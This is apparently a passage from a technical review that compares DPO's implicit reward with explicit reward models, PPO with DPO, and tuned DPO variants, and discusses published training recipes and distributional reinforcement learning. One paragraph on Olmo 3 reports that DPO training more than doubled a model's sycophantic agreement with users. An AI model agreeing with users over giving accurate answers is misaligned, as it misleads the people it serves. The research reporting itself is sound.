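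The derivation of DPO showed that an unrestricted policy can represent any pattern of preferences that an explicit reward can. Swamy and colleagues point out that it is much easier to get an implicit reward from a policy, which only requires taking logarithms, than to get the best policy from an explicit reward, which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Two networks that can express the same preferences can therefore differ in how easily they learn them.

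The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 50%.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on each of three preference datasets (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with human labels). They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three training sets.

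| Starting model | Own dataset, explicit | Own dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

The explicit and implicit rewards did about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit reward did better for all nine combinations of model and training set, by between 1 and 5 points. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward trailed by 2.0 points on the other datasets even though it led by 3.6 on held-out pairs.

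Lin and colleagues also changed only the prompts or only the responses. In one test, Gemma-2B learned from summaries of Reddit posts and ranked summaries of news articles. In another, it ranked new responses that Llama-3-8B models had written to UltraFeedback prompts. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

The implicit reward did better in some comparisons. Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena ranked UltraFeedback pairs slightly better with the implicit reward, and on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, it scored 60.1% with the implicit reward and 56.3% with the explicit one. The training settings also differed, because Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately. They trained DPO for two epochs and the explicit model for one epoch at five times the learning rate.

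Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Yong Lin, the first author of the 2024 paper, is also a co-author of this one. They grouped their tests by whether the wording or the subject changed. The first training set was UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The second was RewardMATH, which contains right and wrong solutions to math problems. The accuracies below are averages over six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

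| Training set | Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Code and general chat | 50.5% | 51.7% |

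In the fifth row, both models had almost perfect accuracy on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy was close to chance on mathematics from another source. Razin and colleagues count this change of source as a change of wording, although two sets of mathematical problems can also differ in other ways. In the last row, neither model had learned anything useful for the new subjects.

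The UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. The explicit reward lost 8.7 points under paraphrasing and translation, while the implicit reward lost 4.4, so the gap narrowed. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out pairs already differ mildly in wording from the training pairs while resembling them in meaning. This would explain why a gap exists on held-out pairs, but not why it is larger there than after paraphrasing.

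The gap of 10.6 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs is also much larger than the gap Lin and colleagues found on the same dataset, which was under 3 points for every model. Explicit accuracy was fairly similar in the two studies, so most of the discrepancy comes from the implicit reward. The different starting models may contribute to it. Training settings may too, though Razin and colleagues report similar results with other learning rates and values of β.

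Even the implicit reward's lead on mathematics and code is uncertain. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83% and the implicit reward 72% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which also cover mathematics and code.

### Learning from the words

Razin and colleagues propose that the implicit reward relies more on the particular tokens in a response, while the explicit reward relies on the hidden embedding, which reflects the meaning of the text. For example, suppose the possible answers to a prompt are "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope", and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the only training pair, "yes" is preferred to "no", and β = 1.

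Suppose also that the hidden embeddings stay fixed. A gradient step on the policy then changes only the unembedding vectors of the two tokens in the pair, raising the logit of "yes" and lowering that of "no". For the explicit model, let the hidden embedding after each answer be a single number that measures agreement, with 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −1 for "no" and −0.8 for "nope". The table shows the rewards after a step that gives each model a margin of 1 on the training pair.

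| | yes | sure | no | nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| Explicit reward | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The explicit model has learned to score "sure" above "nope", although neither was in the training data. The implicit reward gives them the same score because both lost probability in the same proportion when "yes" became more likely. More training on the same training pair would never give them different scores.

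Razin and colleagues prove a general version for gradient descent, assuming one-token responses, fixed hidden embeddings and training pairs that both models can fit. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit model's vector u converges to the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin, so the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem covers new responses but not new prompts. Razin and colleagues report that Im and Li proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

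In longer responses, training can even move the implicit reward of synonyms in the wrong direction. The change in a new response's implicit reward is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Each term is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings times a coefficient that depends on the tokens. For a preferred training response, the coefficient is positive when the tokens match, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms usually are.

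Fixing the hidden embeddings puts the policy at a disadvantage, because it removes the main way that learning about one token could affect another. The experiments on likelihood displacement showed that these effects matter and can be undesirable. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters in their experiments.

One experiment used statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The preferred responses were four short expressions of agreement, and the dispreferred responses were four short expressions of disagreement. Four small models learned to rank these responses perfectly, for both old and new statements. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward ranked them correctly only 2% of the time.

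An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the wording of the responses may be partly responsible. Both preferred paraphrases began with "My response would be", while half of the dispreferred training responses began with "My judgement". Training the policy to avoid the second phrase would also make "My" less likely as a first word, which would lower the implicit reward of the preferred paraphrases. Razin and colleagues describe this kind of surface cue, but a different set of paraphrases might have produced a less severe failure.

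They also tested a reward model that is given the response and asked whether it is good, with the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. This model handled the paraphrases as well as the ordinary explicit reward model did, which supports their account more cleanly because it shows that using token probabilities as a score doesn't in itself cause the problem. The difference is that this model predicts a verdict after reading the response, while the implicit reward adds up the probabilities of the response's own words.

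### A harder target

A rival explanation is that DPO has to learn to write good responses, while a reward model only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to rank responses correctly without learning to write correct ones. Its implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if its probability of writing a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's. With δ = β = 1, a policy that initially writes one correct response in a billion could rank perfectly and still write fewer than three in a billion.

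An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, confirmed this. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Pythia-1B was trained on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through networks of ten points. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes when given one attempt per network.

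This rules out the simplest form of the explanation. Swamy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues argue more subtly that the policy has to learn a value for every token, and that this value depends on how the reference policy would continue. The experiment with cycles is a weak test of this argument, because the values are very simple when success is rare. Suppose a valid route earns a reward of 1, β = 1, and the reference policy completes a valid route from a given partial route 0.1% of the time. The value of the partial route is then log(0.999 + 0.001e), or about 0.002. Almost all of the reward falls on the last few tokens, so the policy's target is hardly more complicated than the reward. In summarisation the reference policy often succeeds, so early tokens matter more.

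If the policy's target is harder, DPO should need more data to learn it. Shi and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the better and the safer of two responses. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 samples, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model, with a linear layer that outputs the reward. All models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. With both kinds of label, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO as the number of samples fell.

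Shi and colleagues take this as support for their theorem on sparse rewards, but the experiment does not show that sparsity caused the difference. A policy that learns from individual words would also need more examples, because they would have to cover more of the ways to say the same thing.

The two theories describe separate mechanisms. In the model that Shi and colleagues analyse, tokens share parameters through their features, so learning about one token can carry over to others. The policy is still harder to learn because its target is more complex than the reward model's. Razin and colleagues prove that a gap can exist even with one-token responses, where there are no later tokens to plan for and the two targets are equally complex.

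### Removing the reference policy

An ordinary comparison of DPO with a reward model changes two things, as Swamy and colleagues note. DPO breaks the reward into a sum over tokens, and it also measures each response against the reference policy. To separate these, they trained three reward models of the same size on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries:

- a global model, which is an ordinary explicit reward model;
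- a token-wise model, whose reward is the log-probability of the response with no reference policy;
- a DPO model, whose reward is the usual implicit one.

They first compared the likelihood each model assigned to held-out human choices. The global model did best and the DPO model worst, so both changes reduced the quality of the reward. They then used each model to pick the best of N summaries, and GPT-4o judged the selected summaries. The summaries came from the fine-tuned policy or the offline DPO policy, so they differed from those in the human comparisons. As N increased, the models' win rates settled into the same order as their likelihoods.

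Razin and colleagues also removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and the gap between it and the explicit reward remained. Regularisation towards the reference policy therefore can't be the main cause, though it may add to the gap. Regularisation may not explain even the smaller difference between the token-wise and DPO models. Before training, DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response, while the token-wise reward is the log-probability under the fine-tuned policy. If that policy already tends to give good summaries a higher probability, the token-wise model has an advantage before training begins.

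Razin and colleagues also trained explicit reward models on the hidden embeddings of all the tokens in a response, instead of only the last, to test whether embeddings of unfinished text mislead the implicit reward. The gap remained here too.

Swamy and colleagues attribute the global model's advantage to the simplicity of the reward. They found that an explicit reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy, but it doesn't show that the token-wise model is worse because the policy's target is difficult, since reliance on surface tokens would produce the same ranking.

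The paraphrase test is the best evidence for surface cues, because a harder target does not explain why a policy that ranks the original answers perfectly would reverse its ranking when the wording changes. The sample-size experiment and the three-way comparison fit either explanation. Neither explanation predicts that the implicit reward would do better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues expect that other factors also affect generalisation.

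### Ranking by reward and ranking by probability

A policy can have high ranking accuracy without being more likely to write the preferred response, because the implicit reward measures only the change in a response's probability relative to the reference policy. Wills and colleagues credit this warning to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen et al., 2024). Ranking by implicit reward and ranking by probability can disagree in either direction, as the table shows for two pairs with β = 1.

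| | Reference probability | Trained probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, preferred | 1% | 3% | 1.10 |
| First pair, dispreferred | 20% | 10% | −0.69 |
| Second pair, preferred | 30% | 24% | −0.22 |
| Second pair, dispreferred | 10% | 9% | −0.11 |

The implicit reward ranks the first pair correctly, but the policy is still more than three times as likely to write the dispreferred response. The implicit reward ranks the second pair incorrectly, although the policy usually writes the better response. Wills and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that methods such as DPO often improve preference accuracy only modestly, perhaps partly because of the reference policy's influence.

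Razin et al. and Lin et al. measure the accuracy of the implicit reward, so their results concern how well a DPO-trained policy judges responses. They are most relevant when developers use the policy to label new data. Lin et al. tested this use by training Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and then running two more rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to every prompt, a reward model chose the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs.

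The first DPO stage raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the policy's implicit reward. The comparison covers one small model on one benchmark, but both runs used the same loss, starting policy and original preference data, so the difference came from the reward that chose the new pairs.

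## Benchmark comparisons and published training recipes

Most published comparisons of preference methods rank complete trained models by their benchmark scores. These scores depend on the loss, the data, the source of the responses, the training settings and the judge. A higher score therefore shows that one implementation did better than another on a particular task, but not which of these factors was responsible.

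A method can outscore an equally good one just because researchers tried more settings for it. Suppose the scores of both methods vary across settings around the same average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers report the best of 20 settings for one method and the best of 3 for the other, the first will score about 2 points higher on average.

### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported the first wins for DPO over PPO in 2023. They used both methods to train models to summarize Reddit posts, starting from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When human judges compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36%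 for DPO and 26% for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so tuning gave DPO no obvious advantage.

For dialogue, "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which the model beat an untuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The paper therefore used a rough stand-in for PPO, sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better, but this doesn't compare DPO with a working PPO run.

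Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO could do much better, and in 2024 they identified three changes that helped it. They used much larger batches, let the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy, and normalised the advantage, which is PPO's estimate of how much better a response scored than expected. The table shows their results for Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Each figure is the percentage of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved.

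| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO with advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| PPO with a moving reference policy as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO would have looked far better than the basic version of PPO, but the final version of PPO outperforms it. Normalisation and larger batches mainly affect how reliably the optimiser improves the objective. The moving reference policy changes the objective itself by weakening the pull towards the starting model.

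PPO also did better on the other tasks. On HH-RLHF conversations with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% after PPO, 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO, which made it write meaningless code. But ordinary DPO learned from stored correct and incorrect programs, while PPO tested the policy's own programs during training, so the difference can't be attributed to the loss alone. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained nothing on APPS from PPO either.

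Xu and colleagues' results on the SafeRLHF dataset show how much DPO depends on data preparation. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, 55.4% of the trained model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%.

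Removing the pairs of safe responses reduced DPO's helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, because only those pairs were labelled by helpfulness. The main comparison nevertheless used this version of DPO. PPO scored 1.69 for helpfulness and 99.5% for safety. Its large lead over DPO in helpfulness is partly due to removing those pairs.

### Data, algorithm and reward model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the parts of preference training separately. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model already fine-tuned on instructions, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table compares DPO and PPO on five preference datasets. Each dataset had about 61,000 pairs except Chatbot Arena, which had about 20,000. The starting model's average score was 56.8.

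| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised both algorithms' scores by 6.3 points. Across a wider set of 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The preference data therefore mattered much more than the algorithm in this experiment.

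The average also combines differences that go in opposite directions. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better at safety, but almost all of that difference came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO reduced safety more than PPO did. On the other four datasets, the two were about equally safe.

Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and changed only the reward model. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average to 62.8 and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%.

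Both algorithms started from the same model and used the same preference pairs, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. However, Ivison and colleagues didn't include online DPO, so the 0.7-point difference combines the effects of a separate reward model, online responses and a different loss.

### Variants of DPO after tuning

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss, usually with benchmark results that favour the new one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses from the same fine-tuned starting model. They tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each loss, then reported each loss's best result.

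The losses are either pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss separately pushes the preferred response's score up and the dispreferred response's score down. DPO gives the same loss for implicit rewards of 3 and 0 as for 1.5 and −1.5, because the margin is 3 in both cases. A simple pointwise loss, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), is 0.74 for 3 and 0 but 0.40 for 1.5 and −1.5, so training would keep moving the scores even when the margin is already large.

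The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model scored 2.6%, and the confidence intervals extend about 2 points on either side.

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

After tuning, the four pairwise losses were within 2.5 points of each other, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The pairwise losses averaged about 5 points more than the pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, none gives one group a larger advantage. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B but not with Llama 3.2 3B, and on Reddit summaries seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%.

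The methods were not all tuned equally. SimPO, which removes the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length, was tried at only one learning rate in the 8B experiment, yet it scored highest. The pointwise losses were tried with at least as many settings as the pairwise ones, so a smaller search can't explain why they did worse.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't improve the ranking. They expect this to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on an easy task and too little on a very hard one for either a pointwise or a pairwise loss to do well.

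Some earlier claims about these methods came from differences in training procedure. ORPO and ASFT originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and had no β. Giving ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4% in the same experiment. Adding and tuning β improved ASFT by a further 8.3 points in the larger experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Both gains are larger than the differences between most of the tuned losses.

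IPO and DPO generally have different population optima, but their Arena-Hard scores differ by only 0.1 points. This is possible because two quite different policies can win equally often against the benchmark's baseline. Benchmark scores can't show that two methods are equivalent or refute a proof that they are.

### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 losses from the DPO family on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with five runs each. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO on GSM8K. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

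Li used the same learning rate and the same β = 0.1 for every loss instead of tuning them for each one. But β doesn't have the same meaning in every formula. In DPO it multiplies the log-ratio of a whole response, while in SimPO it multiplies the average log-probability per token. SimPO also subtracts a target margin γ, which Li set to 0.5. To reach this target with β = 0.1, the average log-probability per token has to be 5 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept γ/β at 0.5 in their 8B experiment, so the required difference was a tenth as large.

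The losses may also differ in quality even though there were no significant winners. ORPO scored 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, but this 4.1-point gap didn't pass the strict threshold for 20 losses with five runs each. Li also found that a software bug had removed the effect of the random seed from part of the study. After fixing it, Li repeated the runs for five algorithms and got the same rankings.

With 7 billion parameters, the order reversed. SimPO was best at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%. Part of this reversal is due to answer formatting. The scores count only answers in the expected format, and Li reports that a more flexible rule raises the fine-tuned model's score by 3.9 points, to about 80.3%, and lowers SimPO's by 4.9, to about 80.9%. This shrinks the gap between them from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The choice of algorithm mattered little outside the training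 task. When 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on GSM8K with five different algorithms, their scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH, a set of harder problems.

The effect of changing DPO's settings can be larger than the effect of using DPO at all. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. They measured chat quality in Elo points, where the difference between two models gives a predicted win rate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 points apart, so the best version should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the starting model was 176 points, a predicted win rate of 73.3%. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

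The best settings also changed with the size of the model and the dataset. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat tended to fall as models grew. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat was one fifth of the best rate for a group of fixed tests covering mathematics, science and other skills. A researcher could therefore change which method ranks first by choosing which benchmark to tune on.

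The DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to these choices. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst, choosing the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave an average of 0.62 for chat and 0.50 for the fixed tests. For the smallest model, this method led to the worst setting for chat. This matches the analysis of gradient descent, in which a policy can reduce its loss on preference pairs without writing better responses. Mahadik and colleagues found that benchmark scores after 20–30% of training helped predict which settings would end up best, so careful tuning doesn't require a full run for every candidate.

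New variants continue to appear with claims of better results. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports beating the best tuned SimPO results, though it does slightly worse than another variant, AlphaDPO, on one Llama 3 model. Such improvements may be real, but the tuned comparisons are a reason to treat a gain of a few points over another pairwise loss with caution until other researchers have tuned both methods on the same model and data.

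### Changes to the loss in Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Developers training models for release care more about getting a good model than running a controlled comparison, so they change several parts of the recipe at once. For Llama 3, Meta applied DPO after supervised fine-tuning and mostly used the newest preference data, whose responses came from the best models of earlier rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes two changes to the loss.

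In one change to DPO, Meta's developers left special formatting tokens, including the token that ends a response, out of the loss. With these tokens included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. The developers suspected that the loss was pushing the probability of the same tokens up in preferred responses and down in dispreferred ones. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to frequent tokens in general, on the grounds that a few common tokens dominate the gradient, and reports improvements on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

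The other change was to add 0.2 times the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the loss. Like the supervised term that Razin and colleagues tested, this term counteracts likelihood displacement, but it also changes the population optimum. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, annotators prefer B in two thirds of comparisons, and β = 0.1. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss produces B 99.9% of the time. Minimizing the added term alone gives B a probability of two thirds, and minimizing the combined loss gives it about 74%. A proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum therefore doesn't apply to this version of the loss.

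Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used a length-normalised version of DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a more recent family of open models, credits this variant to Meng and colleagues, who proposed SimPO, and to Lambert and colleagues, who developed Tülu 3. The variant keeps the reference policy but divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. If training makes every token 1% more likely in a preferred response of 400 tokens and a dispreferred one of 100, the log-ratios are about 4 and 1. The margin in ordinary DPO is then about 3β, even though the per-token change is the same in both responses. After dividing by length, the margin is zero. This removes an incentive that comes from length differences in the data, but it also replaces the implicit reward that DPO's derivation requires.

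### DPO in newer recipes

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model family, describes using DPO to improve a model's abilities beyond what supervised fine-tuning can achieve, a purpose that has little to do with approximating RLHF. The stated reason is that once a model is strong enough, imitating the available responses no longer helps, but the model can still learn from the contrast between such a response and a worse one. This approach, called delta learning, assumes that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response.

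*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the composition of one Olmo 3 preference dataset. In 125,000 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the dispreferred one. A GPT model labeled another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 contained multi-turn conversations. In the first group, the label depends only on which model wrote the response, so no minority choices limit the margin.

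The choice of pairs also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user instead of giving an accurate answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage. The rate was lower when the model trained only on the GPT-labelled pairs than when it trained only on the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. Both runs used the DPO loss, so a sycophancy benchmark would rank the two resulting models differently because of their data.

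In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, DPO comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematical problems. OLMo 2, an earlier version of Olmo, also used RLVR after preference training. DPO therefore doesn't replace all reinforcement learning in these recipes. The increase in sycophantic agreement persisted after RLVR, but other effects of DPO may not, so the final model's score doesn't measure the effect of DPO alone.

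These developers also tune DPO for each model. The OLMo 2 developers tried five learning rates on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models and chose a lower one for the larger model (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The Apertus developers tested learning rates, values of β and batch sizes for offline, length-normalised and online DPO, and also compared ways of combining offline with online training. They warn that scores are comparable only within each table, because the checkpoints and evaluation methods changed during development. These optimisation choices show that in 2026 developers were still choosing between versions of DPO by experiment.

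### Why adoption is weak evidence

A developer can have good reasons to choose DPO even if another method would produce a better model. Ivison and colleagues note that DPO needs less computation and engineering than PPO. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. The performance claim is relevant evidence, but its strength depends on how well Meta tuned PPO, as Xu and colleagues' results show.

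Companies and academic groups have also favored different methods at the same time. In 2024, Xu and colleagues observed that ChatGPT and Claude used reward models and PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO. The companies had more resources for reinforcement learning, and the academic groups had public preference datasets that DPO could use directly. Since each method was adopted in a different setting, adoption is not strong evidence that either one is better.

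Developers choose a preference algorithm as part of a whole training pipeline. In Olmo 3, large and small Qwen models supply ready-made preference pairs, which suit an offline pairwise loss, and a later RLVR stage can improve skills that DPO did not. Switching to another algorithm might require different data, settings and a different final stage. Developers rarely train that alternative with the same care, so their reports can show that a recipe with DPO works without showing that DPO was the best choice for it.

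## The same question for other learning methods

In other areas of machine learning too, a proof about optima can be a poor guide to what training produces. In distributional reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks (GANs), methods that share an ideal solution often produce different models. In importance weighting, by contrast, changing the weights can move the optimum a long way but leave the trained model almost the same.

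### Predicting a mean or a whole distribution

In reinforcement learning, an agent's return is the sum of its future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The standard approach learns the expected return of each action in each state. Distributional reinforcement learning learns the probability of every possible return, but the agent still chooses actions using only the mean, picking the action with the highest one. Even so, in 2017 the first distributional algorithm, C51, did much better on many Atari games than an algorithm that learned only means.

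*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares the two approaches by giving both learners the same experience. Suppose both store a separate estimate for every state and action. For one action, the distributional learner predicts a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the expected learner predicts the mean, 5. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the predicted return is 4 or 20, again with equal probability. With γ = 0.5, this experience suggests a return of 3 or 11 for the original action, with a mean of 7.

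With a step size of 0.1, the first learner changes its estimate to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2. The distributional learner mixes the old and new distributions in the same proportions, so 0 and 10 each have probability 0.45, and 3 and 11 each have probability 0.05. The mean is again 5.2, because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means of the distributions in it.

Two learners that start with the same means therefore have the same means after every update and choose the same actions. This equivalence is stronger than the one between DPO and RLHF, since it covers all of training, including the end point. It also rules out one explanation for C51's success. Predicting a distribution can't make the estimated means less noisy in this setting, because both learners have the same means in every run.

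Practical algorithms store probabilities only for a fixed grid of returns. If the grid is 0, 5 and 10, the algorithm splits the probability of a return of 3, assigning 40% of it to 0 and 60% to 5, which preserves the mean. Lyle and colleagues prove that the equivalence still holds after this step if the grid covers every attainable return. It also holds for linear models under further conditions, including an evenly spaced grid and a gradient taken with respect to cumulative probabilities. It fails if the gradient is taken with respect to the individual probabilities instead, even if the other conditions hold.

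A nonlinear model can break the equivalence in a single step. In an example from the same paper, the possible returns are −1, 0 and 1, the model gives each a probability of one third, and the target is a certain return of 0. The model's mean and the target's mean are both 0, so a learner that predicts only the mean makes no change. The distributional learner has to lower the probabilities of −1 and 1. It computes the cumulative probabilities with logistic functions, and one of them has an input feature twice as large as the other's, so its logit moves four times as far. After one step, the probabilities of −1 and 1 are 0.317 and 0.271, and the mean has fallen to about −0.05.

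The experiments followed the theory fairly closely. In a grid world of 12 by 12 squares, the distributional method with cumulative gradients performed identically to ordinary Q-learning when both used the same random seed. Lyle and colleagues then used two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a double pendulum. On the pole task with 624 fixed features, the distributional versions learned more slowly than a linear version of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns means. The theory had predicted that one of the distributional versions would match linear DQN, and Lyle and colleagues attribute the difference to initial predictions that did not sum to 1.

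When a small neural network learned the features, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same performance. Another distributional algorithm, which replaced C51's softmax and cross-entropy loss with linear outputs and a squared loss, did less well, and performed far worse than C51 on the pendulum. Predicting a distribution was therefore not enough to produce C51's advantage. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax.

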